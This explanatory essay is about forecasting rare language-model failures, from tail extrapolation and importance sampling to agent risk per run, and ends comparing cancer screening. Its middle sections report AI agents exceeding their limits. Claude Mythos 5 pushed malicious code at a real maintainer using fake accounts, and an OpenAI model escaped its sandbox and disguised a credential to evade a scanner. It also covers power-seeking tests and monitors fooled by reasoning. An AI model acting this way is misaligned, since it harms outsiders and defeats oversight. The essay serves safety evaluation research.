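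A model that answers a request safely once may still give a harmful answer if it is asked many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% in the first test but only 64% in the second, so the first test did not detect the difference in safety between the two models.

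Sampling thousands of responses per query takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly chose one specific harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would produce it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a single pass gives the probability of each token in the sentence, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence. That probability understates the danger, because the model could word the same information in many other ways.

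From the elicitation probabilities, Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of *n* queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once.

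If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ*, the chance that it does not cause a failure is 1 − *pᵢ*. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of no failures at all, so:

aggregate risk = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*)

A million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, have an aggregate risk of 63%. (The same formula gives the cumulative risk over the steps of a long agent run, if the steps are independent.) At a billion responses a day, even an average elicitation probability of one in 100 million gives a 99.995% chance of at least one failure each day. Aggregate risk is the right measure for a failure that must never happen. For failures that each do limited harm, the expected count, which is the sum of the *pᵢ*, is more useful.

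### Extending the tail

All three quantities depend on queries that are too rare to appear in the test. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each of the *m* test queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*).
3. Rank the scores. For the *i*-th highest, estimate the survival probability *S*, the share of all possible queries that would score higher, as *i* / (*m* + 1).
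4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
5. To find the score that one query in *n* exceeds, set *S* = 1/*n* and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*. Then convert back with *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The conversion to ψ is necessary because a rising line through the raw probabilities would eventually exceed 1, the maximum for a probability. A ψ score can be any number, and every score converts back to a valid probability.

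The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding a high score ψ is:

*S* = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ) / β)) ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ) / β)

Here μ and β are constants that set the distribution's position and spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is −(ψ − μ) / β, which is a straight line in ψ. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls as training grows that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. They do not prove this, but they then test whether the forecasts work.

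In an invented example, developers test 999 queries. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the top ten scores lie exactly on a line. The highest has a score of −2.22 and an estimated survival probability of 1/1,000. The tenth has a score of −2.63 and an estimated survival probability of 10/1,000. The line has *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5.

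| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 45% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds about 0.41 to the score. The probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻²·⁷, with the exponent shrinking by a third each time.

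Using the line to average the elicitation probability over the whole distribution gives about 1.3 failures per million responses, or 1,300 a day at the reference volume. Averaging over the 999 test queries alone would give about 170 a day. More than 90% of the forecast failures come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, where no data support the line. If the developers had instead drawn one response to each of the 999 queries, they would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing a failure, and the rule of three would have given them an upper bound of 3 million a day.

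### How close the forecasts came

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each, a Claude model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries designed to extract a particular piece of information. The researchers split these into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast the worst query in each deployment for two Claude models and their base versions, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

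The 86% figure applies to forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900. Across all combinations of sizes, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten, but the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than 2,000-fold on average. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 100-fold with 100 queries to 22-fold with 1,000.

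The alternative was a log-normal fit, which draws a bell curve through all the scores instead of a line through the top ten. The curve's shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, and this method did worse at predicting extreme ones. The table gives both methods' errors as factors, again averaged on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query | 50-fold | 230-fold |
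| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned choices: worst prompt | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The line's worst-query forecasts for misuse were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces part of this tendency to the formula *i* / (*m* + 1). On average, the highest scores belong to rarer queries than the formula assumes, which makes the fitted line rise too steeply.

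Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that did not rely on one exact sentence. They sampled each query 100 or 500 times and counted the responses that contained a key term. When no test query produced a key term in more than half of its responses but a deployment query did, the method predicted this in 75% of cases.

### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

The last two rows of the table come from an experiment on misaligned choices, which are closer to scheming than answers about chemicals are. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that each told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an assistant in a field such as sales, medicine or education. The model answered multiple-choice questions, 41 about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one example from Anthropic's summary of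 the study, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the model can either create new policies, which counts as power-seeking, or analyse existing ones.

Here the elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the misaligned option under a given system prompt. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit, and were too low 24% of the time. They were probably this accurate partly because the model often chose the misaligned option, and a forecast has little room for error when the true value is near 100%. When no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the model past 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal fit. The two methods did about equally well at forecasting averages over groups of ten questions.

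Behaviour frequency matters more than the worst prompt for forecasting daily counts. With an 11-fold error, if the forecast is 1,000 harmful prompts a day, the true figure could be 90 or 11,000. Such a forecast is still useful when the alternative is wrong by a factor of thousands. However, none of the experiments measured deception, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an option on a questionnaire differs from seizing power when the chance arises.

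### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, that users do not adapt to the model, and that the tail stays straight. In the experiments, the first two assumptions were guaranteed because the researchers drew both sets of queries at random from the same pool. The third had to hold only for simulated deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than their tests. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion a day is a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but simulating them was too expensive.

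Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real people's prompts from the toxic part of the WildChat collection. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low at some deployment size. At the size where the forecast was furthest off, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models did not have consistently better forecasts.

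This was a hard test. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, less than half the number in Anthropic's smallest evaluation sets, and the quoted factors come from the least favourable size for each model. With 5,000 prompts, forecasts of a similar offensive-word score for one small model were slightly too high on average. The results therefore show that the method's tendency to err on the safe side is unreliable, not that it always underestimates on real prompts.

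Forecasts can be too low because the tail curves upwards, or because deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test misses. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of a kind that causes a failure 20% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, and a forecaster could not then find them by studying the other queries more carefully. At the reference volume, they would arrive 10,000 times a day and cause 2,000 failures, more than the 1,300 in the worked example.

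Users who keep rephrasing a refused request cause a similar problem, because the forecast assumes that people draw their queries at random, while these users are searching for the rare wording that gets a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%.

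Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster, by training the model until its worst failures fall where the line predicts. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentle version of this training cut the squared forecast error to about a third and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. A stronger version reduced the error more, but the resulting models answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks.

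### Importance sampling

Researchers can also estimate a rare probability by making the failure common and then correcting for having done so. This is importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that fails often, and count each failure as 1 divided by how many times likelier the altered model was to produce it:

estimate = average of (failure, 1 or 0) × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

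Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and an altered version does so once in five. In the simplest case, each harmful answer is 2,000 times more likely under the altered version, so it gets a weight of 1/2,000. About 100 of 500 responses from the altered version will be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the original model's true rate. If the researchers sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

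Angell and colleagues built their altered models by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations, which made refusals less likely. For a given query, they matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The technique also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, on 20 leading questions each. It requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. It also measures only the risk of one query, and the other half of the problem is how often people send queries like it.

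Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the chance that a random input triggers a rare output. They used three very small language models and chose single-token outputs with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

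Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. Both methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no inputs that trigger the failure, while activation extrapolation can estimate the probability without finding one.

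Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their ranking of the methods depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. If underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, activation extrapolation ranked above their own, less biased method. That ranking would suit a developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to permit a release, but it would mislead one who wanted the most accurate count of minor deceptions.

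Testers without access to a model's weights can approach a rare event in stages. They might find the worst 10% of prompts, generate variations that are at least as bad, find the worst 10% of those, and repeat. Three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach, with as few as 200 evaluations, to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses. The prompts were strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary rather than messages from people, so the paper presents the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

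### Which methods have faced real use

Among these methods, only OpenAI's deployment simulation has produced forecasts that researchers then compared with a model's behaviour in real use.

| Study | What it estimates | What the researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Risk in a large set of queries, from a small one | Held-out queries that a model wrote |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | The worst prompt, by the same method | Other real prompts, replayed on open models |
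| Wu and Hilton | Chance that a random input triggers a given token | 4.3 billion random inputs to small models |
| Angell and colleagues | Chance that one query produces harm | 10,000 responses to each query |
| Williams and colleagues | Rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT | Real responses after release |

The simulation by Williams and colleagues cannot reliably find new behaviours that occur in fewer than about 0.003% of responses, and extrapolation would be most useful for these. A developer with private traffic could test the two methods together by fitting the line to 1,000 replayed conversations and checking its forecast against a million others. This would use real queries instead of synthetic ones and test whether the tail stays straight over a thousandfold range. Forecasting for a billion conversations a day would still require extrapolating by another factor of 1,000.

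For deception, such a test would also need a very accurate grader. Lies can be worded in many ways, so researchers would have to sample many responses to each query and have a model judge them. If the grader wrongly flagged one honest response in 1,000, even a query that never led to deception would have a measured elicitation probability of about 0.1%. In the worked example, the riskiest of the 999 queries had a true probability of only 0.01%. The grader's errors would hide that risk, and researchers would extrapolate the line from the queries whose honest responses were most often flagged.

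## Two agent incidents in 2026 that test rates did not foresee

A deception rate per response suits a chat, where a person reads each reply before sending another message. But an agent may take thousands of steps before anyone looks at its work, and two incidents in 2026 showed that a low rate per response is a poor guide to how a model will behave over a run that long. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test. The same month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a long-running model because of failures that its pre-release tests had missed.

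### The AISI test

In AISI's security exercise, AI agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, submitted malicious code to a public project, and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

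AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%.

That interval assumes independent runs, but one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI had also misconfigured the task in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed it had to exceed its remit to succeed. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents that had everything they needed acted the same way.

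### Replaying the incident

In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of the model's part in the incident, rather than the security failures around it. In the technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary before letting the model continue. They made up to 16 edits, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Another AI model simulated the internet's responses, so nothing Mythos 5 did in these reruns reached a real person.

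The researchers ran 225 replays with each of ten models, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification. The models continued the attack in 42% of replays, counting preparations as well as attempts. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with every clarification in place, so its true rate in that condition is probably above 89%. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 31%). Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

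The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, yet it kept attacking when they let it work. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. A test that only asked questions would have rated all six models as much safer than they were.

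A replay starts from a point that Mythos 5 had reached on its own. For any other model, it measures what that model does with somebody else's half-finished attack. The chance of an attack from a fresh start has two factors:

chance of attack = chance of reaching that point × chance of continuing from there

The replays estimate only the second factor, and a model can have a high value for it while rarely reaching that point.

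### A hundred other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the behaviour was limited to one run. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. When a model held back, they read its reasoning to find the main reason it gave.

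| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
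| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero support different forecasts. GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it expected the attack to fail, so its rate could rise wherever attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly did not attack because it considered the attack wrong or out of bounds, but by the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 3% if only the 100 scenarios count as independent tests.

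Mythos 5 scored 60% in the simulated runs, but took unsanctioned action of any kind in only 21% of its runs in the original exercise. The simulated runs began after everything else had failed, and the AI model that wrote the scenarios had guidance on what tends to provoke such behaviour. Small changes in the instructions also affect the rate. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Unsanctioned action fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

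### Two kinds of suspicion

The measured rate in these simulations could be too high if a model thinks its targets are simulated and attacks more freely than it would in reality, or too low if it suspects its alignment is being tested and behaves better.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% rate may therefore overestimate how often it would act this way on the real internet. But a model's statement that its surroundings are simulated is weak evidence that it would act differently elsewhere, since Mythos 5 also said that a real person was simulated. It often argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also use.

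Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models mentioned this far more often and attacked far less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that their results cannot separate the two explanations. If awareness is responsible, the fall in attacks from 60% to 1% or less would not carry over to real use, where models have less reason to suspect a test.

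### How often the situation arises

None of these figures measures how often such situations arise, which the sum over situations also requires. A thousand more replays would narrow the interval around 12% but would not help estimate how many agents will face such a situation next year.

Anthropic's searches of its own records give a rough idea of how rare such incidents are. In a separate assessment published in September, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. One involved Mythos 5. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. In August it came across a fourth, a single run, in transcripts the search had missed. It then searched about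 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In a simulated copy of one exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

| What the rate is a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated copies of the exercise, Mythos 5 only | about 80% |
| Security tests with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
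| All transcripts searched | 1 in 69 million |

The last two rates cover several models, and either could be too low if the searches missed cases. None of the three rates covers customers' use, where Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely because customers do not ordinarily tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have safeguards.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, on which Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehave about 30% of the time. The same models scored 1% and 0.3% in AISI's scenarios, so rates from two tests built around similar incidents can differ by a factor of 30 or more.

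### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's incident involved a general-purpose research model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the failures that led the company to withdraw it.

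In the first incident, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the software barrier that limited its access to the outside world, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had tried less hard and given up. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

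In the second incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It wrote this purpose openly in its reasoning and in comments to the user.

OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, on the principle that tests should match real use in run length as well as in tasks. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI then restored limited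 access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

### Risk per step and risk per run

The earlier models that gave up after a few attempts had fewer chances to do something wrong. To compare their rates with that of a model that keeps going for hours, an analyst has to choose a unit of exposure to divide incidents by, such as a step, an hour or a whole run.

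Suppose that an agent has the same chance *h* of a bad act at every step, regardless of what came before. The formula for aggregate risk in Anthropic's forecasting study then gives the chance of at least one bad act in a run of *T* steps:

risk per run = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

| Chance of a bad act per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 2,000 steps | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
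| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% | nearly 100% |

If agents commit a bad act on 0.01% of steps, a test of 1,000 single steps has a 90% chance of finding none, but nearly one in five runs of 2,000 steps contains at least one. At a billion steps a day, agents would commit 100,000 bad acts a day, however the steps are grouped into runs. With 2,000 steps per run, about 91,000 of the 500,000 daily runs would contain at least one bad act.

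The AISI incident looks much worse when measured per run than per step. Mythos 5's 17 unsanctioned actions affected 21% of its 43 runs. If those runs averaged 2,000 steps (an invented figure) and each action took one step, the actions made up 0.02% of steps, which would look reassuring as a score for a chat model.

False alarms accumulate the same way. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps would interrupt 86% of harmless 2,000-step runs. OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards cautious and has since been adjusting them to interrupt less.

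### Why steps are not independent

Treating *h* as constant is a simplification for several reasons, one of which is that runs differ. Suppose that one task in ten has no permitted solution, and that the agent's chance of a bad act is 0.1% per step on those tasks and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.01% per step, but only 8.6% of runs of 2,000 steps would contain a bad act, compared with 18% if *h* were constant. Some of those runs would contain several. The AISI incident shows this kind of clustering. Its 17 actions affected nine of the 43 runs, but if they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 14 on average.

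The chance of a bad act also changes during a run, since a first bad act can make the next more likely. Järviniemi and colleagues took the 25 replays in which Mythos 5 attacked despite all 16 clarifications, and questioned it after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. New evidence does not seem to have caused this shift. Another model judged that in 18 of the 25 replays the results of Mythos 5's actions were evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise, and that in only one were they evidence for a link.

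Summaries can also carry a mistake forward. The summary Mythos 5 wrote during the original run called real people "personas", so every later step started from that error. The researchers had to correct it before they began their experiments. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, so an agent may become less likely to follow a rule the longer it works.

The formula can allow for all this. Let *hₜ* be the chance that the first bad act comes at step *t*, given that the run has been clean until then. Then the following is exact, whether or not the steps are independent:

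risk per run = 1 − (1 − *h₁*)(1 − *h₂*) … (1 − *h_T*)

Testers can estimate *hₜ* only from runs that reach step *t*. Suppose an agent never misbehaves in its first 1,000 steps, while it still has legitimate ideas to try, and then has a 0.02% chance of misbehaving at each step. Its risk over 2,000 steps is 18%, the same as with a constant 0.01% chance per step. A test that stops after 1,000 steps will find no misbehavior however many times testers run it. More runs will lower the upper bound given by the rule of three, but that bound applies only to runs of that length.

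Early stopping affected AISI's tests too. Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate might have been higher with a higher limit. Souly and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because models were often still stuck at an early stage of the attack when the run ended. Testers could correct for this by treating a stopped run as unfinished instead of clean, as medical researchers do with patients who leave a trial early.

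OpenAI points out that each action in a sequence can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. A grader that reads steps one at a time would record a failure rate of zero for such a run, and multiplying that rate by any number of steps still gives zero. This is the main argument for grading whole runs. But a grader that reads the whole run can still be misled. Anthropic found that new monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed its own Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

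### What one incident can establish

One incident refutes a forecast that something will never happen. It can also rule out very low rates for the set-up in which it occurred. If Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in only one in a million exercises like AISI's, the chance of seeing at least one attack in 43 runs would be about 1 in 23,000.

A single incident is much less useful for estimating a rate. If one incident turns up in *n* independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number in another *n* runs is about 0.025 to 5.6, a 220-fold range. A company that finds one incident in its first million agent runs and then moves to 500,000 runs a day should expect between one incident every 79 days and nearly three a day. OpenAI published neither the number of runs its model had completed nor the number that went wrong, so outsiders cannot make this rough calculation for its incident.

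The choice of *n* can also make an incident look more common than it is. People study an incident because it happened, and the 122 runs at AISI are only a small part of the testing that laboratories and institutes do. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per run is likely to happen somewhere once testers have made several million runs, and whoever sees it will calculate a high rate from their own small *n*. Undetected incidents can make the rate look too low. AISI noticed its incident because an agent sent data through an anonymity network, which set off a general security alert. AISI might not have counted an agent that did the same damage over an ordinary connection.

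## Cancer screening: false alarms, missed cases and harmless findings

Cancer screening also misses tumours without anyone noticing at the time, but a missed tumour often grows until it causes symptoms and a doctor diagnoses it. Screening programmes can therefore count many of their misses, which AI developers can seldom do. They have also learned that correctly detecting a cancer does not always help the patient.

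### One round of mammography

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, analysed 458,175 US screening examinations that used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, which links mammograms to cancer registries, so the researchers could see which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year. Radiologists call back women whose images look suspicious. (They call this "recalling" a woman, which has nothing to do with the recall of a test.) For every 1,000 women, the results were:

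| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Called back** | 5.8 | 77.6 | 83.4 |
| **Not called back** | 0.8 | 915.8 | 916.6 |
| **Total** | 6.6 | 993.4 | 1,000 |

Recall was 87% and the false-positive rate was 7.8%. Precision was 6.9%, or about 13 false alarms for each cancer found. Screening programmes can tolerate this many false alarms because a callback leads first to more images, not to treatment. After those images, doctors recommended a biopsy (removing some tissue to examine it) for 16 or 17 of the 83 women called back, and 32% of the women recommended for biopsy had cancer.

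Standard digital mammography, the older technique, had almost the same recall over the same years, but its precision was lower, at 5.2%, mostly because its false-positive rate was higher, at 9.8%. Radiologists also differ in how often they call women back. With tomosynthesis, the middle half of radiologists called back between 6.4% and 10.3% of women, so the programme's false-positive rate is an average over radiologists with different cutoffs.

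### False alarms over ten years

Women attend screening repeatedly, and each examination raises their chance of having had at least one false alarm. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) estimated that chance over ten years, using nearly 3 million examinations from the same consortium.

| Screening | Tomosynthesis | Digital mammography |
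|---|---|---|
| Every year | 49.6% | 56.3% |
| Every two years | 35.7% | 38.1% |

The formula for the risk of a long agent run gives almost the same results. Annual tomosynthesis had a false-positive rate of 6.8% per examination, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.068)¹⁰, or 51%, over ten examinations. But the chance varied widely between women. Among those in their forties who had tomosynthesis every year, the ten-year chance of a false alarm was 31% for women with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for women with extremely dense ones. Ho and colleagues left out each woman's first mammogram, which is more likely than later ones to produce a false alarm, so the chance is higher for a woman just starting screening.

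### How programmes learn what they miss

An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. Counting these cancers requires following everyone who tested negative, usually by matching screening records to a cancer registry. A second US collection of mammography results, the National Mammography Database, has no such link, so, as Onega and colleagues point out, it can supply callback rates, detection rates and precision, but not recall.

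Counting interval cancers also takes years. AIHW's *Performance of the screening program*, from Australia's health statistics agency, gives callbacks and cancers found for 2023, but interval cancers and recall only for 2018 to 2020. Callbacks are much easier to count, and quality standards reflect this. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, covers 11 sets of breast screening guidelines. All 11 use the callback rate as a measure of quality, and 7 use the interval cancer rate.

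Some interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier mammogram, so missing them isn't the radiologist's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 31% and none in the other 69%, even in hindsight. If the same 31% applied to interval cancers in the US figures, recall would be 96% for cancers that were visible at the time, compared with 87% for all cancers that appeared within a year.

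Counting misses by interval cancers can also make a programme look too good. If a radiologist misses a slow-growing tumour and the next screen finds it, the programme records a success and no miss. Measured recall also depends on the length of follow-up. The US figure counts cancers diagnosed within one year. A Swedish trial with up to two years of follow-up found a recall of 74% for ordinary screening, even though two radiologists read each mammogram. The longer follow-up must explain part of the gap, because more cancers have time to appear. A stricter standard for callbacks may also contribute, since the Swedish radiologists called back only 1.9% of women.

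### Verification bias and spectrum bias

Without follow-up, an evaluator may fall into verification bias, the error that arises when people mostly check the cases a test has flagged. Suppose that 10,000 men take a test and 1,000 of them have cancer:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive test** | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| **Negative test** | 600 | 7,900 | 8,500 |

Doctors perform a biopsy on all 1,500 men who test positive and on a random 1% of the rest, which is 85 men, 6 of whom have cancer. The test caught 400 of the 406 cancers found by biopsy, so its recall appears to be 99%, but its true recall is 40%. The apparent false-positive rate makes the test look worse than it is. It is 93%, because 1,100 of the 1,179 cancer-free men who had a biopsy tested positive, while the true rate is 12%. Precision is correct at 27%, because the doctors checked every positive result.

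Weighting the sample corrects this. Each of the 6 cancers represents 100 among the men who tested negative, which gives an estimate of 600 missed cancers and the correct recall of 40%. But because the estimate is based on only 6 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 25% to 65%. Narrowing it would require biopsies of many more men with no sign of disease.

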